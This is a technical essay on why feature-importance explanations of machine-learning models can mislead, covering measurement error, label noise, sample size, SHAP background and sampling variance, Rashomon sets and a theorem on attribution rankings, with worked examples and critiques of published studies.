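Suppose the outcome is Y = X₁, ρ = 0.9, and an instrument records W = X₁ + U, where U is independent error with variance 0.25. The proxy X₂ has no measurement error. W has variance 1.25, 80% of which comes from X₁. Psychologists call this share the *reliability* and usually consider 0.8 acceptable.

A least-squares model with the features W and X₂ has weights that satisfy

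1.25b₁ + 0.9b₂ = 1

0.9b₁ + b₂ = 0.9.

The solution is b₁ = 0.19/0.44 ≈ 0.43 and b₂ = 0.225/0.44 ≈ 0.51, so the proxy gets more weight than the true cause. With error variance s², the weights are

b₁ = (1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ² + s²) and b₂ = ρs²/(1 − ρ² + s²).

These formulas do not depend on the number of cases, so a larger sample makes the estimates of 0.43 and 0.51 more precise but does not move them towards 1 and 0. Random noise in Y would not change the weights either, but it would make the estimates less precise.

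Importance scores show the same reversal. Permutation importance is 0.47 for W and 0.52 for X₂. With both features, the squared error is 0.11. Refitting without W raises it by 0.082, to 0.19, and refitting without X₂ raises it by 0.092, to 0.20. Held-out data would give the same ranking, because the proxy X₂ predicts Y better than W does as recorded. The scores are right about the model and the recorded data but misleading about what determines Y. The model cannot subtract U because, unlike the noise that a suppressor cancels, U appears in no other feature.

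The ranking therefore depends partly on which feature is measured more accurately. If only X₂ had measurement error, the weights would be 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. If both had an error variance of 0.25, the weights would be 0.58 and 0.30. In a search for the gene that drives a tumour, measuring that gene less accurately than a correlated one could move the correlated gene to the top of the list. *MEBoost* (2017) points out that with more features, error in one of them can bias the weights of all the others.

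In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show how larger samples make false conclusions more likely. In their example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. They simulated 120 days and tried to account for heat using people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4. Ice cream sales still had a correlation of 0.33 with deaths after adjustment for the ratings, compared with −0.02 after adjustment for the recorded temperature. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to add information beyond the heat ratings.

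They also calculated how often an irrelevant feature would wrongly appear significant in a test at the 5% level. With a reliability of 0.8, the rate was 9% for 300 cases and correlations of 0.4, and 25% for 30,000 cases and correlations of only 0.2. With a reliability of 0.4, the rates in the same two settings were 19% and 76%. False findings were most common at moderate reliability, because very poor measurements obscure every relationship and very good ones allow a proper adjustment.

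Knowing the causal order does not remove the problem. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* uses the example of testing whether energy intake is related to blood pressure once sodium intake is known, with both intakes self-reported. The correlations and the statistical test are the same whether sodium intake affects energy intake or the reverse.

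### A simulated steel furnace

Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, tested how measurement error affects explanations of nonlinear models. They simulated about 10,000 batches of steel from an electric arc furnace and trained models to predict the carbon content from features such as arc power and oxygen supply. The simulation let them calculate the true rate at which carbon content changes with each feature. They added random noise to the features in the training data but kept the labels and the evaluation data clean. They scored how well the explanations matched the true rates over 50 random splits of the data. A perfect match scores 1, and random explanations score about 0.55.

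As the noise increased, predictions became less accurate, and so did the explanations based on gradients or local effects. However, a little noise improved these explanations for LightGBM, a program that builds many decision trees in sequence. Kantz and colleagues suggest that the noise smoothed the model's otherwise jagged slopes.

Shapley attributions and LIME matched the true rates of change poorly even without noise, but neither method measures rates of change. The scoring rule further disadvantages Shapley attributions because it multiplies both the true rate and every method's score by the feature's value before comparing them. In a linear model with weight β, the true rate and a correct gradient both become βx, but a correct marginal Shapley score, β(x − μ), becomes βx(x − μ), which does not match even if the model is perfect. The researchers acknowledge that their metric favours methods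 that measure effects. They also added noise to every feature in proportion to its range, so the experiment did not test a badly measured cause alongside a well-measured proxy.

### Remedies for fitted flips

The simplest way to check whether a model has fitted label noise is to compute feature importance on cases it did not train on. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) recommends comparing permutation importance on training and validation data, since a feature that matters only on the training data may be a source of overfitting. The held-out labels can also contain random flips, which weaken the scores by the factor 1 − 2ε but do not favour the features that the model used to memorise its training cases.

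A ranking still needs a threshold, because some feature always comes first, even if all are irrelevant. *ShadowVIMP* (Müller, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Alzheimer's disease that kept the 15 highest-ranked biomarkers. That rule would have selected 15 even from pure noise. Random control features offer a better threshold. The analyst adds columns that cannot predict the label, trains the model on all the columns, and keeps only the real features that outscore every control. With k controls, an irrelevant feature with the same distribution outscores all of them with probability 1/(k + 1). If Ayad and colleagues' dataset had included 20 controls, X₂ would have had about a 1 in 21 chance of outscoring them all at 50% label flips.

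The controls can be random numbers or shuffled copies of the real features, which keep each feature's distribution. *When Features Beat Noise* (2025) uses normally distributed random numbers but also tries shuffled copies. With the copies, its method selected nine features instead of six for detecting credit card fraud and six instead of seven for predicting student performance, with little difference in test scores.

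Boruta, a widely used program, compares the scores of the original features with those of shuffled copies. It shuffles each copy separately, which destroys the correlations among them. This can make the comparison unfair, because correlation can inflate the scores of the original features even when none of them is informative. Müller and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all the copied columns, so the copies keep the original correlations with one another but have no connection to the label. Repeating the procedure gives each feature a p-value, which the analyst can adjust for the number of features tested.

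Taking the majority of several labels per case reduces label noise if annotators make independent mistakes. If each annotator is wrong 25% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 16% of the time and the majority of five about 10%. Cleaner labels also narrow the range of models that fit the data about equally well.

### Remedies for measurement error

Repeated measurement reduces the proxy's advantage in the two-feature example, provided the errors are independent. Averaging two readings halves the error variance, which lowers the proxy's weight from 0.51 to 0.36 and raises the other feature's from 0.43 to 0.60. With four readings, the weights are 0.22 and 0.75. Repeated readings also make it possible to estimate the error variance, which is half the variance of the difference between two readings. Held-out data and control features do not correct the proxy's advantage, because X₂ predicts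 Y in new data and would easily beat random columns.

An analyst who knows the error variance can correct for it. Subtracting 0.25 from the variance of W changes 1.25 to 1 in the first equation, which gives b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. But when features are strongly correlated, the result is very sensitive to the assumed error variance. Assuming 0.15 gives weights of 0.66 and 0.31, and assuming 0.35 gives 2.1 and −1.0.

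*Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) treats the true value of the feature as missing and describes several ways to estimate its relationship with the outcome. Regression calibration replaces each reading with the expected true value given all the recorded features. Multiple imputation draws several plausible true values and combines the results. All such methods need information about how the readings relate to the true values, such as a validation study that measures some people with a more accurate instrument. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the true values and their relationships together. These models keep the rate of false findings near the intended level if their assumptions hold, but they often need surprisingly large samples.

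The corrected weights describe how the outcome depends on the true values, but they predict poorly from noisy readings. Applied to W, the corrected weights of 1 and 0 give a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.11 for the uncorrected weights. A hospital could therefore keep the uncorrected model for prediction, while a researcher looking for the cause of the disease would need the corrected analysis.

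## Sample size and the precision of explanations

An importance score from a finite dataset is an estimate, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score. "Sample size" can refer to four numbers here, each of which controls a different source of variation.

| Sample | Its use | What changes with a new draw |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases | Fitting the model | The model, and so every explanation of it |
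| Evaluation cases | Averaging errors or attributions into an overall score | The overall score of a given model |
| Background cases | Filling in hidden features | The attributions for a given model and person |
| Perturbations | Probing the model with altered copies of one case | The attributions for a given model, person and background |

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would have on average. If the four draws are independent, their variances roughly add, so the largest source dominates the total. Suppose training variation gives a score a standard error of 0.20 and the other three sources contribute 0.05 each. The total standard error is 0.22, and eliminating the other three would lower it only to 0.20.

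### Training cases and correlated features

Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression to n cases from the two-feature example. Each fitted weight then has a variance of

σ² / (n(1 − ρ²)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise ε. With 100 cases and σ² = 1, the standard error is 0.10 if the features are uncorrelated and 0.23 if ρ = 0.9. Getting it back down to 0.10 takes 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 times as many cases, or about 526. Only the part of a feature that the other feature does not predict helps to separate their weights, and at ρ = 0.9 that part has just 19% of the feature's variance. The n in the formula counts only the cases that bear on the estimate, so a weight for a small subgroup, or a rule that covers 20 patients, is much less precise than the size of the whole dataset suggests.

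The errors in the two weights also tend to have opposite signs. A sample that makes the weight of X₁ too low usually makes the weight of X₂ too high, which makes a wrong ranking more likely. The difference between the weights has a standard error of √(2σ²/(n(1 − ρ))). For 100 cases this is 0.14 without correlation and 0.45 at ρ = 0.9. The true difference is 1, so with 100 cases the features are still nearly always ranked correctly. With 20 cases at the same correlation, the standard error rises to 1.0, and the irrelevant X₂ gets the larger weight in about one sample in six. The sum of the two weights is much easier to estimate, with a standard error of only 0.10 for 100 cases at ρ = 0.9. Estimating the pair's joint effect therefore takes far fewer cases than finding out which feature is responsible.

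More data improve flexible models less predictably than they improve a regression of the correct form. In *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) simulated data from twelve formulas and trained random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on 50,000 and then 500,000 cases. For one formula with sudden jumps and uncorrelated features, ten times the data lowered the average squared error of the fitted function from 0.214 to 0.050 for neural networks, but only from 0.097 to 0.072 for boosted trees. The error of a regression of the correct form would have fallen by 90%. More than half of the boosted trees' remaining error was bias, which does not average out over repeated samples.

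Liu and colleagues conclude that correlation increases both bias and variance at either sample size, but their results include exceptions. For another formula, with 500,000 cases, raising the correlation from 0.25 to 0.5 doubled the neural networks' error from 0.018 to 0.036, but the neural networks' variance and the boosted trees' bias both fell. Most of these results concern predictions, or curves of the average prediction against one feature, rather than importance scores. The one importance test they describe in detail used 500,000 cases and 50 features. When the features were uncorrelated, all three algorithms identified the 30 that mattered, but at a correlation of 0.5 the neural network gave small scores to some of the 20 irrelevant ones.

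### More features than cases

Having many features reduces precision even if they are independent. With p independent, normally distributed features, the average variance of a least-squares weight is σ²/(n − p − 1). For 100 cases and unit noise, this gives a standard error of 0.10 with 2 features, 0.14 with 50 and 0.33 with 90. With more than 100 features, each column in the sample is an exact linear combination of the others. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, as with two identical columns.

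Scoring each feature separately avoids this problem, but some features will correlate with the outcome by chance. Suppose a laboratory measures 10,000 independent genes, all unrelated to a disease, in 100 patients. The strongest correlation with the disease will still be about 0.4, and about two dozen genes will have correlations beyond 0.3 in either direction. An added gene with a real correlation of 0.3 could easily miss the top 20. With 1,000 patients, the strongest chance correlation would be only about 0.13, and the added gene would stand out.

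*Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) measured how well such rankings replicate for neural networks that combine different kinds of molecular data. It ranked 351 molecules by their SHAP scores after each of many training runs. The eight molecules with the best average ranks mostly stayed in the upper part of the list, but even they ranged from the top 1% in some runs to near the middle in others. A biologist who trained one network and followed up its top molecule might therefore be studying one that rarely ranks first. The experiment repeated the training without drawing new samples, so a replication in new patients would probably agree even less.

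### Confidence intervals for importance

Analysts often compute an overall SHAP score by averaging a feature's absolute attributions over the evaluation cases. In a linear model with a normally distributed feature, the standard error of this average is about 0.75/√n times the average, where n is the number of cases. That is 11% of the average with 50 cases and 3% with 600. A few hundred cases are therefore enough to rank features whose scores clearly differ.

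That calculation treats the trained model as fixed, but retraining can change the ranking too. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) repeated both the training and the ranking on new random splits of air-quality data in *φ-test*, a paper on attaching p-values to Shapley-based rankings. For each pair of repetitions, they compared the two lists of five features with the highest SHAP scores. The average overlap, meaning the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.88 for boosted trees and 0.54 for neural networks. An overlap of 0.54 corresponds to between three and four shared features out of five.

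A confidence interval that treats the trained model as fixed leaves this variation out. Suppose two analysts each fit a regression to 100 cases from the two-feature example at ρ = 0.9, and one gets weights of 0.7 and 0.3 while the other gets 1.3 and −0.3. Both results are ordinary, since the standard error is 0.23. On new data, the permutation importance of X₁ is 1.02 in the first model and 3.30 in the second, compared with 2 in the true function. With 10,000 evaluation cases, the first analyst's 95% interval would run from about 0.97 to 1.07 and the second's from about 3.2 to 3.4. Each interval is accurate for its own model, but neither contains 2, and more evaluation cases would only narrow them.

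Williamson and colleagues construct intervals for a different target, the population importance that they define as the accuracy lost when the best possible predictor has to do without a feature. Let V(f, P) be the accuracy of predictor f in population P. The true population is P₀ and its best predictor is f₀, while Pₙ is the sample of n cases and fₙ the predictor trained on it. The error in the estimated accuracy then splits into three parts:

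[V(f₀, Pₙ) − V(f₀, P₀)] + [V(fₙ, P₀) − V(f₀, P₀)] + rₙ.

The first bracket is the error from measuring accuracy on a finite sample, and the second is the accuracy lost by using a trained predictor instead of the best one. The remainder rₙ shrinks faster than the first bracket under suitable conditions.

The second bracket can be small even though flexible models learn slowly, because f₀ is the most accurate predictor and small departures from it barely reduce accuracy. If predictions typically differ from those of f₀ by 0.05, the mean squared error rises by only 0.05² = 0.0025. An average over 10,000 cases with unit variance has a standard error of 0.01, four times as large. If the predictor's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the second bracket becomes negligible and an ordinary interval based on the first bracket is valid in large samples. Small samples with many features may not meet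 this condition, and a learning algorithm that keeps missing part of the pattern will not meet it at any sample size.

The usual formula for the interval breaks down for features with no importance. Population importance cannot be negative, and when it is zero, the best predictors with and without the feature are the same function, so their sampling errors cancel almost completely. Williamson and colleagues had found such features difficult to assess in earlier work, and their general framework adds a valid test for them. Measuring accuracy with and without the feature on separate halves of the data prevents the cancellation but widens the interval.

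Bootstrapping is a common way to account for training variation in importance scores. The analyst draws n cases from the dataset with replacement, retrains the model, recomputes the scores, and repeats this many times. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) applied bagging, which trains each model in an ensemble on its own bootstrap sample, to data from Framingham, a long-running heart study. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one model and ranked at the bottom in some others.

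Several mistakes can make a bootstrap interval misleading. Resampling only the evaluation cases, without retraining, reproduces the fixed-model interval. If an analyst draws a bootstrap sample and then sets aside 20% of it for testing, about 55% of the test rows have an exact copy among the training rows, so a model that memorises cases looks better than it is. Evaluating each model on the cases its bootstrap sample left out avoids this. Each bootstrap sample also contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, so a regression with 80 features and 100 cases usually loses its unique solution when refitted to a bootstrap sample. If the score is a square or an absolute value, every bootstrap estimate is positive, so the interval excludes zero even for an irrelevant feature.

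### Background cases and perturbations

In a linear model, an error in a feature's background mean directly shifts that feature's marginal Shapley scores. In the earlier loan example, each extra 10,000 of income lowers the predicted risk by two points. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000, the mean of 100 background cases has a standard error of 2,000, and an error of that size shifts the income scores by about 0.4 points. The shift is the same for every applicant, so explaining more applicants does not average it away. It can change the sign of the score for someone whose income is near the mean.

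The SHAP documentation suggested that 100 background cases were enough. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, using 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They trained one neural network to predict death in hospital, drew 100 random backgrounds of each size from 100 to 1,000, and explained the same 13,476 admissions each time. For a linear model, ten times as many background cases should cut the variance of the attributions about tenfold. For the neural network, going from 100 to 1,000 cases cut it by between 5-fold (heart rate) and 23-fold (sodium).

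The rankings also became steadier, but less so in the middle. Yuan and colleagues divided the ranked features into quarters and measured how often each quarter contained the same features. With 1,000 background cases, the overlap was 0.94 in the top quarter, 0.86 in the next and 0.99 in the bottom. This is probably because scores in the middle are close together, so a small change reverses their order. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) also found that one feature came first in 96 of 100 trained models, while the middle ranks varied.

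Random sampling of perturbations also makes explanations vary. With 15 features there are 32,768 possible sets of revealed features, and Kernel SHAP evaluates only as many as its budget allows. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kernel SHAP chooses sets when the budget is 1,200. It first takes all 30 sets that reveal or hide exactly one feature, then all 210 that reveal or hide exactly two. It draws the other 960 at random from the remaining sets, so two runs on the same model and person use different sets.

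Kelodjou and colleagues reduce the randomness by filling the budget in order, starting with the sets that reveal or hide the fewest features. Their version also takes all 910 sets that reveal or hide three features, which leaves only 50 random draws. With a budget of exactly 30 or 240, there are no random draws, and the result is identical every time. This repeatability does not guarantee precision, because the software omits the same sets in every run and repeats any resulting error.

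### Separating the model from the explainer

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the variation in explanations from training with the variation from the explanation software. They used four datasets, two with 392 and 988 cases and two with about 45,000. In one set of runs, they trained five versions of a model with different random seeds and kept the explainer's settings fixed. In the other, they kept one model and drew five different backgrounds of 100 cases. For each person, they compared all ten pairs of explanations.

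On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did, with exceptions for some types of model. On the two large datasets, redrawing the background changed them more. This is roughly what one would expect, because models trained on more data tend to resemble one another. A background of 100 cases, however, is no more precise in a large dataset than in a small one, and can be less precise. In the smallest dataset, the 100 background cases are almost a third of the 313 training cases, so different backgrounds share many cases, which lowers the variance of a background mean by about a third.

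Hwang and colleagues do not claim that dataset size causes the pattern, since the four datasets also differ in other ways. Their experiment also understates training variation because it changes the seed but not the training data. The effect of the seed alone depends heavily on the kind of model. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), the average overlap between top-five lists after retraining was 0.76 to 0.80 for tree ensembles and 0.38 for a neural network.

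The choice of background could change even the top feature. With a transformer network, the top feature differed in at least one of the five runs for 8% and 11% of people in the two small datasets, and for 68% in Give Me Some Credit, a large credit dataset. The attributions changed little, but many were so close in value that small changes reordered them. In an extreme case, the network gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, and no two of the five explanations had the same top three features. For a typical applicant in that dataset, three features appeared in the top three in at least four runs.

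Explanations disagreed less when the background contained more cases. In Give Me Some Credit, the three leading features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background cases and in 19% with 1,600. In the smallest dataset, which has eight features, disagreement almost disappeared when Hwang and colleagues used all the training cases as background and evaluated all 256 sets of features. The 988-case dataset has 16 features and so 65,536 possible sets, of which the software evaluated only 1,024. With the full background, the three leading features still differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for neural networks, and this remaining disagreement comes from the random choice of sets.

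Precision of this kind takes a lot of computing time. Explaining 9,000 people in the Give Me Some Credit data with 100 background cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. The time grows in proportion to the number of background cases, so 1,600 would take about 16 days. A popular shortcut replaces the background with 100 cluster centres, which makes repeated runs agree closely. But for a decision tree on these data, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full background in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for 100 random cases. The cluster centres are a different reference population, so the repeated runs agreed on estimates of a different quantity.

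### What more data cannot fix

A large enough sample can overcome high correlation between features as long as they are not exact copies. The regression formula requires 50 times as many cases at ρ = 0.99 as at ρ = 0, and 500 times as many at ρ = 0.999. No sample is large enough at ρ = 1, as with the identical columns discussed earlier.

Some real features come close to this limit. In breast-cancer data, *worst perimeter* and *worst area* describe the size of the same cell nuclei and have a correlation of 0.98. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on these data and found that the two features swapped places in the SHAP ranking in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. For three other pairs, with correlations from 0.96 to 0.99, the rate was 28% to 42%. The paper calls any specific ranking from a single model an artefact of the random seed, which is fair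 for perimeter and area but too strong for the pair at 28%, which kept the same order in 72% of comparisons. Measuring more tumours would not make perimeter and area less correlated, because both increase with the size of the nucleus.

More data also cannot correct an estimate that converges to the wrong value. In the earlier example of measurement error, the 95% interval for the irrelevant proxy's weight narrows from about 0.40–0.62 with 100 cases to 0.50–0.52 with 10,000, but the correct weight is zero if the question is what determines the outcome.

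## Different models that fit the data equally well

Training returns one model, but other models may predict about as well. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in a chosen class whose error is within a set margin θ of the best:

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}.

Here F is the class of models, L measures error and f* is the most accurate model in the class. The statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts how Breiman used the effect to criticize statisticians who treated a fitted model as a description of nature. Two of them could fit different models to the same data, each judge their own model a good fit, and reach different conclusions.

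In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven kinds of model to predict loan default from credit histories released by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Their test accuracies were between 70% and 74%. For four of the models, the table shows the factor by which the error grew when the researchers shuffled a feature. A value of 1.00 means that the model did not rely on that feature.

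| Model | Accuracy | External risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The logistic regression relies most on revolving debt, and the additive model does not rely on it at all. The standard errors over five splits were at most 0.02, so chance does not explain the pattern. Some of the differences may come from how each model extrapolates to shuffled rows.

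Choosing a model that people can read does not remove the ambiguity. Rudin and colleagues also fitted a seven-leaf decision tree and an eleven-feature additive model, both about 72% accurate. The tree predicts default from combinations of features, while the additive model adds up a separate contribution from each feature. A loan officer could get a different account of what predicts default depending on which model they read.

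### Why good models disagree

In the two-feature example, let the noise in Y have variance σ². A linear model with weights b₁ and b₂ has a squared error of

σ² + (b₁ − 1)² + b₂² + 2ρ(b₁ − 1)b₂.

The true function has weights (1, 0) and an error of σ². Changing the weights to (0.3, 0.7) adds 0.98(1 − ρ). With σ² = 1, this raises the error from 1 to 1.98 if the features are uncorrelated, but only to 1.098 if ρ = 0.9. A margin of 10% therefore admits a model that relies mostly on the irrelevant feature. Its permutation importance is 0.22 for X₁ and 0.88 for X₂, compared with 2 and 0 in the true function. (The earlier formula, 2b², does not apply because this model is not the least-squares fit.)

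Noise in the outcome raises the lowest achievable error, so it widens any margin set as a percentage of that error. If the noise variance σ² is 4, a 10% margin is 0.4, and even a model with weights (−0.4, 1.4) falls within it.

Noise and small samples also make it hard to tell the models apart. On 100 test cases, the model with weights (0.3, 0.7) scores better than the true function about 6% of the time if σ² = 1, and about 22% if σ² = 4. On 1,000 test cases, this happens less than 1% of the time at either noise level. More data help an analyst reject this model in favour of the true function, but the model stays in a Rashomon set whose margin is fixed at 10%.

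### From label noise to simpler models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that label noise leads analysts to choose simpler classes of model, in which a larger share of models performs well. Their argument has four steps, with different evidence for each.

Flipping labels makes a model's loss more variable. If the loss is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for an error, a model that misclassifies a share L of cases has a loss variance of L(1 − L). For a model with a 10% error rate, flipping 20% of the labels raises the error rate to 26% and the variance from 0.09 to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that this variance rises with the flip rate until half the labels are flipped, and they prove similar results for noise that depends on the features.

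More variable losses should worsen generalization, which means a wider gap between the error on training cases and the error on new ones. Suppose K models are within the margin when error is measured on the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for each of them is at most

(2/3n) log(K/δ) + √((2v/n) log(K/δ)),

where n is the number of training cases and v is the largest loss variance among these models. With n = 1,000 and log(K/δ) = 10, raising v from 0.09 to 0.19 raises this limit from about 4.9 to 6.8 percentage points. A higher limit does not prove a wider gap, but the gap did widen when the researchers added label noise to four real datasets and trained decision trees of a fixed depth.

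An analyst who notices the gap will probably choose a simpler class of models, though no theorem covers this step. Semenova and colleagues simulated the decision with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. As they added noise to the same four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees.

The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of a model class that belongs to the Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues prove that the ratio is larger for shallower trees, but their proof covers only fully grown trees on yes/no features. It also assumes, among other things, that every leaf of every good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that some features are too weak to produce a good tree on their own. They also calculated ratios on 19 datasets, for trees or for linear models, and found that the ratio fell as the class became more complex.

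The ratio of good models to all models can rise while the number of good models falls. Suppose 50 of 1,000 shallow trees are within the margin, and 2,000 of a million deeper ones. Switching to shallow trees raises the share of good models from 0.2% to 5% but reduces their number from 2,000 to 50. The ratio matters when searching for a simple, accurate model, but it does not measure whether the good models rely on different features, which is what matters when interpreting the data.

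Label noise can also enlarge the set of good models even when the model class stays the same. Random flips multiply the differences between models' expected error rates by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. A model that is 1.5 percentage points worse than the best with clean labels is only 0.9 points worse when 20% of the labels are wrong, which puts it within a one-point margin. When Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and listed all good sparse trees of depth four, the number of good trees grew on average. The trees' predictions also disagreed more in most of the datasets, but the researchers proved only that an upper limit on this disagreement rises.

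They describe the evidence linking noise to these measures as mostly experimental. They counted trees and compared predictions, not importance scores, so their results do not show that noise makes importance more ambiguous. Large Rashomon sets can also have causes other than noise. Rudin and colleagues point to a standard collection of handwritten digits, which has little label noise but is so easy to classify that almost any method does well.

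### A theorem about rankings

*The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) proves that if a pair of features has opposite attribution orders in two good models, no feature ranking can be faithful to both models, stable and complete. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution in that model. A *stable* ranking is the same for every model, and a *complete* one orders every pair of features.

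In the proof, model f gives j a higher attribution than k, and model f′ does the reverse. A complete ranking must put either j or k first. If it puts j first for f, it must also do so for f′ because the ranking is stable, so it is not faithful to f′. If it puts k first instead, the same reasoning shows that it is not faithful to f.

This follows almost directly from the definitions. The proof uses no facts about correlation or SHAP and does not require the two models to be accurate. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the conflict is "just the definition of the Rashomon property", its name for the assumption that such opposed models exist.

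Reporting j and k as tied avoids the contradiction only if "faithful" is weakened to mean that a ranking doesn't reverse a model's order. A tie is unfaithful to both models under the definition above, because each model gives one of the two features a higher attribution.

The theorem matters in practice only if good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. The paper proves that they do when two features, j and k, are interchangeable. If swapping the features leaves the joint distribution of features and label unchanged, and the model class contains a swapped version of every model, then any model that favours j has an equally accurate counterpart that favours k.

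Correlated features are not always interchangeable. In the two-feature example, only X₁ affects the outcome. In the paper's own experiment on 32,581 loans, for example, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their importance ranking never changed after retraining, because age was about three times as important. The opening claim that ranking correlated pairs "reduces to a coin flip" is therefore too broad.

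It is also unclear how different two features must be for their order to be stable. With a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, the paper reports reversals in 48% of cases in one experiment and none in another.

### Bounds for particular models

The paper also derives how unequally a model divides credit between interchangeable features. For boosted trees, which fit each new tree to the errors of the previous ones, the favoured feature receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as another feature in its group. At ρ = 0.9, the ratio is about 5.3.

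The ratio depends on strong assumptions. A feature's attribution must be proportional to the number of splits on it. Every pair of features in a group must have the same correlation, and features in different groups must be independent. The feature that the first tree splits on must also take a fixed share of later splits. The paper justifies this last assumption with an argument about shallow trees and normally distributed features.

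In simulations at ρ = 0.9, the measured ratio of splits was 1.99 for single-split trees, 1.30 for trees of depth three and 1.90 for trees of depth six. A correction factor brings the formula closer to the results for single-split trees. The researchers checked their proofs by computer. This ensures that the formula's ratio follows from the assumptions, but it does not show that real boosted trees satisfy them.

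The Lasso does not always keep exactly one feature from a correlated group. For example, if two features have a correlation of 0.9 and the same positive effect, a Lasso with a mild penalty and unlimited data keeps both and gives them equal weights.

### How often rankings change

*The Attribution Impossibility* surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common reversals are. It trained 20 boosted-tree models on each dataset, changing only the random seed, and ranked features by average absolute SHAP score. It then compared the rankings of feature pairs with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher.

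By this standard, 52 datasets (68%, 95% confidence interval 56% to 77%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the others. A single pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable, so datasets with many features have more chances to be counted. The 68% is a share of datasets, not the share of rankings or correlated pairs that are unreliable.

The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose order changes at a true rate close to 10%. But the test can also wrongly flag pairs with a lower rate. A pair whose order changes in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they behaved independently, at least one would cross it about 90% of the time. The true share of unstable datasets could therefore be lower than 68%.

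A feature ranking can change because of randomness in the training software or because the data changes. The boosted-tree software drew random subsets of rows and features for each tree. When the researchers switched this sampling off and kept the data the same, every seed gave the same ranking. When they trained on different 80% subsets of the breast-cancer data, 45 pairs of features were unstable even with the sampling off.

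In the breast-cancer experiment described earlier, each model also used a different split of the cases into training and test sets. When all the models used the same split, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435, so part of the original instability came from the different splits.

Two simulations, each with ten features in two correlated groups of five, tested other properties of data. The first kept the correlation at 0.8 and varied the balance between the two labels. Of the 20 pairs of features within groups, 7 were unstable when the labels were equally common, 19 when one label was three times as common as the other, and all 20 when it was five times as common.

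The other simulation had a correlation of 0.9 and removed some of the feature values. The number of unstable pairs rose from 12 with complete data to 20 when 10% of values were missing at random. Removing 5% of values in ways that depended on the data gave 17 or 18 unstable pairs, and removing 20% gave 20 pairs whichever way the values went missing.

The paper's explanation is that rare labels and missing values leave less information to distinguish good models. This is plausible, but the simulations do not compare these datasets with smaller ones that are balanced and complete, so they cannot show whether lost information is the whole cause. They also do not show how large the effect would be in real data.

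### Importance ranges

An analyst can report the range of a feature's importance across all the models that fit the data about equally well (the Rashomon set), instead of ranking features from one model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this range *model class reliance*. They divide a model's error after shuffling a feature by its ordinary error, and find the smallest and largest values of this ratio in the Rashomon set.

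Permutation importance, measured as the rise in error, can also vary across good models. In the two-feature example with σ² = 1, a 10% margin and ρ = 0.9, it ranges over all good linear models from 0.21 to 5.6 for X₁ and from −0.05 to 0.90 for X₂. These ranges overlap, so the analyst cannot say that every good model relies more on X₁. Without correlation, the importance of X₁ would range from 1.4 to 2.6, and that of X₂ would be exactly 0.

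If the whole range of reliance on a feature is well above zero, every good model in the class relies on that feature. If the range stays close to zero, none relies on it much. A wide range shows only that the extremes are possible, not how many models lie near them. The range also depends on the chosen margin and on the model class, since a different kind of model might perform equally well without the feature.

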